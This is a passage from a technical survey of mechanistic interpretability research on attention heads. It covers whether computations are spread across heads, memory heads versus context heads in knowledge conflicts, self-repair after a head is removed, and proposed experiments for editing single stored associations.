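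The decomposition as a whole is still imprecise. With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training compute. A long enough search also finds combinations of pieces marked as unimportant whose removal drastically changes the output. The experiment with q:316 is more reliable than the decomposition as a whole, because it subtracts a known matrix from the query weights and measures attention directly. Explanations that rely on many pieces at once are less reliable.

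### One behaviour in many pieces

Luger and colleagues object that multi-token transcoders, Low-Rank Sparse Attention and autoencoders on attention outputs all use units that each write along one direction. A behaviour that needs many output directions, such as copying or succession, must therefore appear as many units, even if it would be better treated as one. For example, the separate induction units that He and colleagues report for "you", last names and abbreviations could be parts of one rule.

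The splitting also makes counts of shared units hard to interpret. Suppose a layer has two heads that both copy whatever they attend to, and a method divides this copying into 1,000 units, one for each of 1,000 common words. If every unit takes part of its output from each head, the method yields 1,000 units that span two heads, even though the layer has only one kind of behaviour and each head performs it on its own. So the finding that half the units in Pythia-160M span several heads doesn't mean that half of its attention behaviours do.

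Splitting a computation into several units can't make it look shared across heads, because if one head did all the copying, every unit for copying would come from that head. Merging can, because a limit on the number of active units favors replacing two units that usually occur together with one. Suppose one head raises the logit of "you", another marks the sentence as addressed to someone, and both nearly always do so in the same places. A single unit could cover both and would then span two heads, although each head works without the other.

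An arithmetic example from Llama-3.1-8B shows how hard it is to decide what counts as one computation. Given "36+62=", three of He and colleagues' units move information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. He and colleagues treat each unit as an elementary operation, but the results would be similar if a single operation copied the number along several directions and the method had to describe them one at a time.

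Parameter decomposition seems less likely than transcoders to produce artificially narrow units. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the model kept using about 6,500 to 7,000. Transcoders for the same model's MLP layers used nearly all the available units at every size. This is probably because parameter decomposition requires the output to stay correct when any of the unimportant pieces remain switched on. If the method split one piece into many that each fit a few inputs, leaving several of them on would make the output too large or turn it in the wrong direction.

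The method's pieces still have rank one, so a copying head can't be a single piece. Bushnaq and colleagues designed a procedure for grouping pieces into larger components but rarely used it. It groups pieces that matter at the same position, so it might never join the query and key pieces of an induction head, which matter at different positions. In early versions of the method, by contrast, some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the number they read from the residual stream was strongly positive or strongly negative, so the researchers added a penalty that favours pieces that matter less often.

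Jermyn and colleagues had tried to avoid rank-one units altogether. They trained a layer with many ordinary heads to imitate the original, with a penalty for each head of

$$\bigl(\|W_{QK}\|_*\,\|W_{OV}\|_*\bigr)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Simple cases show why $\beta$ must lie in this range. Suppose that two unrelated skip-trigrams each need one direction of strength 1 in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. In separate heads, they cost $1 + 1 = 2$. In one head, both sums of singular values are 2, so the cost is $4^\beta$, which is more than 2 whenever $\beta$ exceeds one half. The penalty therefore separates them.

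Now suppose an induction head needs 64 directions of strength 1 in each circuit. The penalty for a single head is $4096^\beta$, or 512 if $\beta$ is 0.75. Rank-one heads would have to cover all 4,096 combinations to keep every possible match linked to every possible output. Each would add a penalty of 1, for a total of 4,096, so the penalty keeps the induction head whole.

This penalty could distinguish one broad computation from many small ones, which rank-one units can't do. The trained layers included some heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues attribute this to problems with training rather than the idea, and they turned to simpler experiments.

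The QK circuit presents a similar difficulty. When Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of single query and key directions, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and the team struggled to match the original patterns with a reasonable number of active features. In experiments by He and colleagues, units performed much worse when their query and key dimension fell below that of the original heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of one-dimensional heads can't imitate every real head well. They think some computations may fit into two to six dimensions, while others may need nearly as many as a whole head has.

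### What a confirmed example would need

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect some attention computations are spread across heads but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Three of them, Luger, Jermyn and Joshua Batson, had also worked on *Progress on Attention*, which reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" in 2025. The two statements are compatible because the earlier work showed that units spanning heads fit a layer more efficiently, which can be shown without explaining any single computation in detail.

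Luger and colleagues want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear in a few heads together. They exclude the heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku predict line breaks because each is interpretable on its own, although together they do something complex. By the same reasoning, they would probably exclude the "you" unit in Pythia-160M, since it combines two ordinary induction heads. Attention to recent tokens in Bushnaq and colleagues' model would also be a doubtful case, because the clearest head, L1H1, looks like a standard previous-token head and other heads in the layer do a weaker version of the same thing.

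Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Bushnaq and colleagues show that removing one piece of the weights changes attention in several heads, so they call the computation distributed. Luger and colleagues would also ask whether someone studying the heads separately would have missed the computation.

Their requirement combines two conditions that don't always occur together: the individual heads are hard to interpret, and their joint behaviour is hard to see from descriptions of single heads. The "keep in mind" scheme meets only the second. Each head is easy to describe, but neither description alone reveals that the model predicts "mind" after "in" only if "keep" came earlier. The scheme would therefore qualify only if the first condition were dropped. The second condition matters more for anyone who relies on labels for single heads, because the labels would not show that something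 is missing.

The lack of a confirmed example is only weak evidence that there are none. Luger and colleagues describe a possibility in which several heads each have a clear job when most active, but together also perform a further computation through their weak activity. HeadVis studies would tend to miss this computation because they usually begin with the texts on which a head is most active.

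The transcoders from 2025 offer possible evidence that trained models spread computations across heads. Jermyn and colleagues often found units in them that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. A single ordinary head can't do this because attention weights are never negative, but two heads can do it together. One attends to the current token and writes the strength of some property along a direction, while the other attends to the previous token and writes the negative of the property's strength there along the same direction. If the property has strength 1 wherever it is present, the sum is 0 when both tokens have it, 1 when only the current token does, and −1 when only the previous token does, so the pair signals where the property begins and ends. Jermyn and colleagues suggest comparing these units to edge detectors in image processing but don't know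 what the model uses them for.

So far, the pattern appears only in the transcoder's mixing weights, which can be negative regardless of what the heads do. To confirm it, researchers would need to find the two heads, check that their OV circuits write opposite amounts along the same direction, and remove each head in turn. If the pattern is real, removing the second head should make the model signal the property at every token where it is present, instead of only at the first.

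## Whether one stored association can be changed alone

Removing heads can also test whether a head is a memory that someone could edit. If the link from France to Paris is an entry in one OV circuit, a researcher who knows the weights should be able to delete it without disturbing the link from Japan to Tokyo. The three views of a head make different predictions for this edit and for two coarser ones:

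| Intervention | The head is a memory | The head has one job | The head is a fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole head | All its entries disappear, and little else changes | Its job stops, for every token | Several behaviours change, some of them hard to foresee from this head |
| Remove one direction | Many entries weaken slightly if they overlap; one disappears if they don't | Part of the rule fails for a group of tokens | The effect depends on what other heads write |
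| Subtract one pair from the OV weights | That pair disappears, and overlapping pairs change slightly | One token becomes an exception to the rule | The behaviour may survive, or change in unrelated texts |

The effect of removing one direction depends on how many pairs the head stores relative to its dimension. Suppose a 64-dimensional head stores 640 pairs of equal strength, and the source tokens have random directions. If we delete the direction for "France" from the head's input, the head loses the whole "France" pair. Every other source token typically overlaps with "France" by 1/8, so its correct answer loses on average 1/64 of its score, the square of the overlap. Few answers would change, but the 639 small losses add up to the total score of about ten pairs. If the head instead stores 64 pairs whose source directions are at right angles, the same deletion removes one pair and leaves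 the other 63 intact.

### Memory heads and context heads

Most experiments have removed whole heads. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models a false statement followed by a question, such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" A model can answer "Paris" from memory or "Rome" from the prompt. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they measured how sensitive each answer was to each head's output. They called the top 5% of heads for the memorized answer "memory heads" and the top 5% for the prompt's answer "context heads". They confirmed the difference by reading the heads' outputs with the unembedding, which showed that memory heads favoured memorized answers and context heads favoured answers from the prompt.

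They then removed heads, by setting their outputs to zero, to control whether the model answered from memory or from the prompt. To choose the heads, they replaced the false capital with a placeholder, recorded each head's output, and inserted these outputs into the original run one head at a time. On average over eight models, removing context heads raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

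Jin and colleagues selected memory heads using only questions about capitals, but removing those heads from GPT-J also raised the share of prompt-based answers about official languages from 58.5% to 90.6%, so the heads are not specific to capitals. They may store many kinds of facts, or they may pass on facts from MLP layers. In either case, removing them is far too coarse a way to change one association.

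A head can also favour the memorized answer without storing it. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) multiplied by five the attention from two GPT-2 heads, L10H7 and L11H10, to the false answer in the prompt. The share of cases in which the true, memorized answer ranked above the false one rose from 4% to 50%. Both are copy-suppression heads, so they could produce this result without storing any facts.

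Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, dispute the division into two kinds of heads. They tested Gemma-2b on capitals with two kinds of misleading prompts. One contained a single false sentence, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment, and the other a coherent paragraph of invented evidence. They ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the prompt's answer after a false sentence. The table shows the changes in probability for the top four:

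| Head removed | False sentence: prompt's answer | False sentence: memorized answer | False paragraph: prompt's answer | False paragraph: memorized answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

Two of the four heads reverse their effect when the prompt contains a persuasive paragraph instead of one false sentence. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although by Jin and colleagues' definition, removing a context head should lower the probability of the prompt's answer. The reversal occurs whichever definition is used. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes that intervening on a single head may not steer a model reliably. It describes the change in the degree of conflict as slight, but the two kinds of prompt differ considerably.

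Removing more heads can also have a smaller effect than removing fewer. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the probability of the memorized answer was 0.03 in the intact model. It rose to 0.12 when Li and colleagues removed the best single head and to 0.24 when they removed the best three. Removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing each of the ten alone had also raised it.

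They also measured how removing heads by Jin and colleagues' method, in order to strengthen memory, affected questions without any misleading text. This is close to a test of damage to other associations. The table gives accuracy before and after the removal, with the average taken over six kinds of facts:

| Model | Average | Capitals | Book authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 78.1%, 61.2% | 94.1%, 84.3% | 73.0%, 33.3% |
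| Llama-2-7B | 82.5%, 80.6% | 95.1%, 94.2% | 81.4%, 77.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.7%, 80.7% | 94.6%, 93.0% | 55.6%, 75.3% |

In Gemma-2b, the removed heads clearly did more than copy false answers from the prompt, but they did not necessarily store book authors. A head that carries the words of the question to the last position would also be needed to produce the answer. Jin and colleagues had warned that the heads might have other functions, and said they had not explored how pruning affects a model's original abilities.

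Li and colleagues explain the dual role with a toy model in which one OV circuit contains two sets of outer products. One set copies tokens from the prompt, and the other links subjects to facts. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the attention scores for the copied token and the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ are the strengths of the two sets, the model gives the memorized answer when

$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4 .$$

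With $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1$ and equal strengths, copying outweighs recall by 7.4 to 2.7. The score $C_1$ depends on information from an earlier head. If we remove that head, the later head attends to the subject instead and recalls the fact. Removing both heads because both had supported copying would also remove the fact.

The researchers call this "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory", but their proof that training can produce such a head assumes that all embeddings are perpendicular. Like the mixed heads in factual recall, the head is polysemantic and can contribute to an answer in more than one way, but it doesn't need overlapping directions to do so.

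JuICE, their method for controlling the model, runs it twice. It records the outputs of a few heads in the first run and adds scaled copies of them in the second, so the adjustments don't depend on how the heads react to one another. In Gemma-2b, average accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.4% when the prompt contained false paragraphs, and from 78.1% to 79.1% when it contained no misleading text. JuICE uses only heads whose scaling helped, or at least did no harm, in every kind of prompt. Its success suggests that some heads have a consistent influence, even if others change roles.

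### When later components make up for a removed head

A small loss after removing a head doesn't prove that the head stored little, because later components can compensate, as they did in the giving task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and factual prompts. They measured how much each attention layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the same layer's output on other prompts and measured how much the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less than the direct contribution, even though the replacement also deprived later layers of information.

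When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and several MLP layers lowered the top answer's logit less. They had trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the model had not learned to compensate by being trained with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

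$$\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where the first term is the actual change in the correct token's logit, and the second is the change in the head's direct effect on it. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "Paris", and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's direct effect.

They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families, and measured it on a million tokens with Pythia-1B. The repair is usually incomplete, and it varies so much from token to token that they give no overall percentage. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted better without the head. Induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token did not seem to benefit from self-repair, though the evidence is anecdotal.

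Part of the effect comes from the final normalization, because removing a head usually makes the divisor smaller, which enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after, and no other component reacts, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Bigl(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Bigr)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE} .$$

For example, if the logit of "Paris" is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio of the divisors is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed.

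Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They used only the 2% of tokens where each head has the largest direct effect, and they limited each token's share to between 0% and 100%. They warn that the figure is rough and depends heavily on these choices. Elsewhere, they describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

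This kind of repair matters less for which answer ranks first. Apart from a constant term, normalization multiplies all logits by the same number, so it can't return an answer to first place. Suppose a rival in the example has a logit of 6 that the head doesn't affect. The lead of "Paris" then falls from 4 to 3.57 with the repair, or to 3.50 without it. Removing the head therefore looks much milder when measured by the logit of "Paris" than by its lead.

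Later MLP neurons also compensate when a head is removed. Some normally counteract what the head writes and do so less once it is gone. When Rushing and Nanda removed L30H8 in Llama-7B, the single neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. In another model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens, so there is no fixed set of backup neurons to switch off.

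How a head is removed also affects the result. Setting its output to zero, as Jin and colleagues did, can change the length of the residual stream much more than substituting the head's output from another text. Rushing and Nanda recommend either not setting outputs to zero or holding the normalization fixed. They also note that removing a head can put the model in a state that no real text would produce, so some apparent compensation may be a side effect of the experiment.

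### Editing weights and single directions

Several recent studies intervene on something smaller than a head or change weights permanently, but their edits are still broad. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) sets a head's 262,144 output weights to zero or halves them. Rotating a head's output also affects all its entries. *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (2025) adds corrections to head outputs, but as part of a method for inserting many facts together.

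*Beyond Components* scales individual singular directions. Some of these directions consistently push the model towards "he" or "she", and scaling them changes the predicted pronoun. The change applies to every name that the head reads along that direction. A crowded head can't have a separate singular vector for each association, so deleting one direction would be unlikely to delete just one association.

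*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) applies the same decomposition to head output matrices in edited models. It studies "superficial editing", in which a model seems to have learned a new answer but can still return the old one. The researchers removed selected singular directions while the model ran, recorded the probabilities of the old and new answers, and concluded that these directions help cause superficial editing. So after an edit elsewhere in a model, heads can still bring back the old answer, but this doesn't show that they store it.

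Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, comes closest to editing one association in one head, although he adds an association instead of removing one. He trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and tried to install the rule "after A, say B" for pairs of common tokens. He used either one MLP neuron or one of the 64 dimensions of a head, in each case choosing a component that was hardly active. He set its input weights to respond to A and its output weights to raise B. The table shows each edit at the weakest strength that worked:

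| Edited component | Rank of B after A | Rank of B elsewhere | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3.173 |
| One MLP neuron | 578 to 1 | 778 to 782 | 3.181 |
| One dimension of a head | 108 to 1 | 826 to 1,142 | 3.501 |

Oskin counted an edit as successful if B reached the top ten after A, B did not become more likely elsewhere, and the loss rose by less than 10%. By this standard, 32% of the neuron edits succeeded, but only 10% of the head edits did. The head edit in the table narrowly failed because it raised the loss by 10.3%.

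The difficulty came mainly from attention, which averages over the attended tokens and so dilutes the signal from A. The edit must be much stronger to compensate. In separate trials, choosing the head with the clearest signal from A raised the success rate from 1% to 8%. The results therefore don't show that the head held too many associations to store another.

The increase in loss doesn't show which associations the edit damaged. The experiment also uses a quiet dimension to overwrite as little as possible, so it leaves most of the question about overlap untested. None of these studies removes one association from one head and then measures the head's other associations.

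### Predicting the damage from the weights

A decisive test would use a head's weights to predict which other associations will weaken when one is removed, then check the prediction by measurement. The head must pass the counting test described earlier, which requires more correct pairs than dimensions and a control for copying. For each source token $x$, let $z_x$ be the value vector the head computes in ordinary sentences, and let $u_y$ be the unembedding vector of output $y$, both scaled to length one.

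To remove France's link to Paris, we subtract $c\,u_{\text{Paris}}\, z_{\text{France}}^\top$ from the output matrix, where $c$ is the strength of the link. When the head attends fully to $x$, its score for $y$ changes by

$$-c\,(z_{\text{France}} \cdot z_x)\,(u_{\text{Paris}} \cdot u_y) .$$

The next table applies this formula with $c = 1$ and invented overlaps. The overlap with "France" is 0.4 for "Louvre", 0.5 for "Belgium" and 0.1 for "Japan". The overlap with "Paris" is 0.5 for "Brussels" and 0.1 for "Tokyo".

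| Source token | Right answer | Change in its score | Change in the score of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | −1 | −1 |
| Louvre | Paris | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Belgium | Brussels | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Japan | Tokyo | −0.01 | −0.1 |

The worst side effect is on "Louvre", which has the same answer as "France". For "Belgium", the score for Brussels falls, but the score for Paris, its closest rival here, falls further, so the model could become less likely to confuse the two. Predicting such improvements correctly would be a stronger result than predicting damage, because a clumsy edit can do damage anywhere.

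A more careful edit would replace $z_{\text{France}}$ with a vector that still responds to France but responds less to other common inputs. The rank-one edit that Meng and colleagues applied to MLP layers makes this correction. When Oskin left the correction out of that edit, the target still reached rank five, but the edit promoted it seventy times as far on other inputs as the corrected edit did. In a crowded head, any vector that responds to France must also respond to at least one other source token, because the other tokens' value vectors together span the head's whole space.

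The subtraction has a limitation as a test of storage. Its effect on the head's table follows from the formula whatever the head contains, so a correct prediction shows only that we know the input vectors and that the model uses the output. We should therefore also delete the direction $z_{\text{France}}$ from what the head reads. The score of $y$ for source $x$ then changes by

$$-(z_{\text{France}} \cdot z_x)\,(u_y^\top W_O\, z_{\text{France}}) .$$

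This prediction depends on the trained output weights. The deletion should slightly weaken many other pairs if the head stores them along overlapping directions, but affect only France if the directions are separate. Neither result would by itself show whether the head stores a list of facts or applies a general rule, since a head that copies tokens can also represent them along overlapping directions.

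Researchers would repeat both edits for every pair. With 200 pairs, each edit gives 199 predictions about other pairs, or 39,800 in total. They would compare these with predictions based only on word similarity and with predictions from another head's weights. If word similarity predicts the results just as well, the test isn't evidence of anything specific to this head.

The researchers would need to make each measurement twice. The first would hold the attention weights, the later components and the final normalization fixed, and the change in the logits should then match the formula. The second would let them respond, which would show how much of the damage remains after self-repair. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, losing 1/64 of that contribution lowers the logit by only about 0.008. To detect changes this small, the researchers would need to average over many sentences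 and choose a head with a strong direct effect.

Researchers should also run the edited model on ordinary text, including sentences unrelated to the listed pairs. If the fixed-component measurements match the predictions and little else changes, the head is a memory that researchers can edit one entry at a time. If the edit mainly disrupts text that we wouldn't expect it to affect based on the head's own table, as removing one head would in the "keep in mind" scheme, the association belongs to a computation that researchers can't edit through that head alone.
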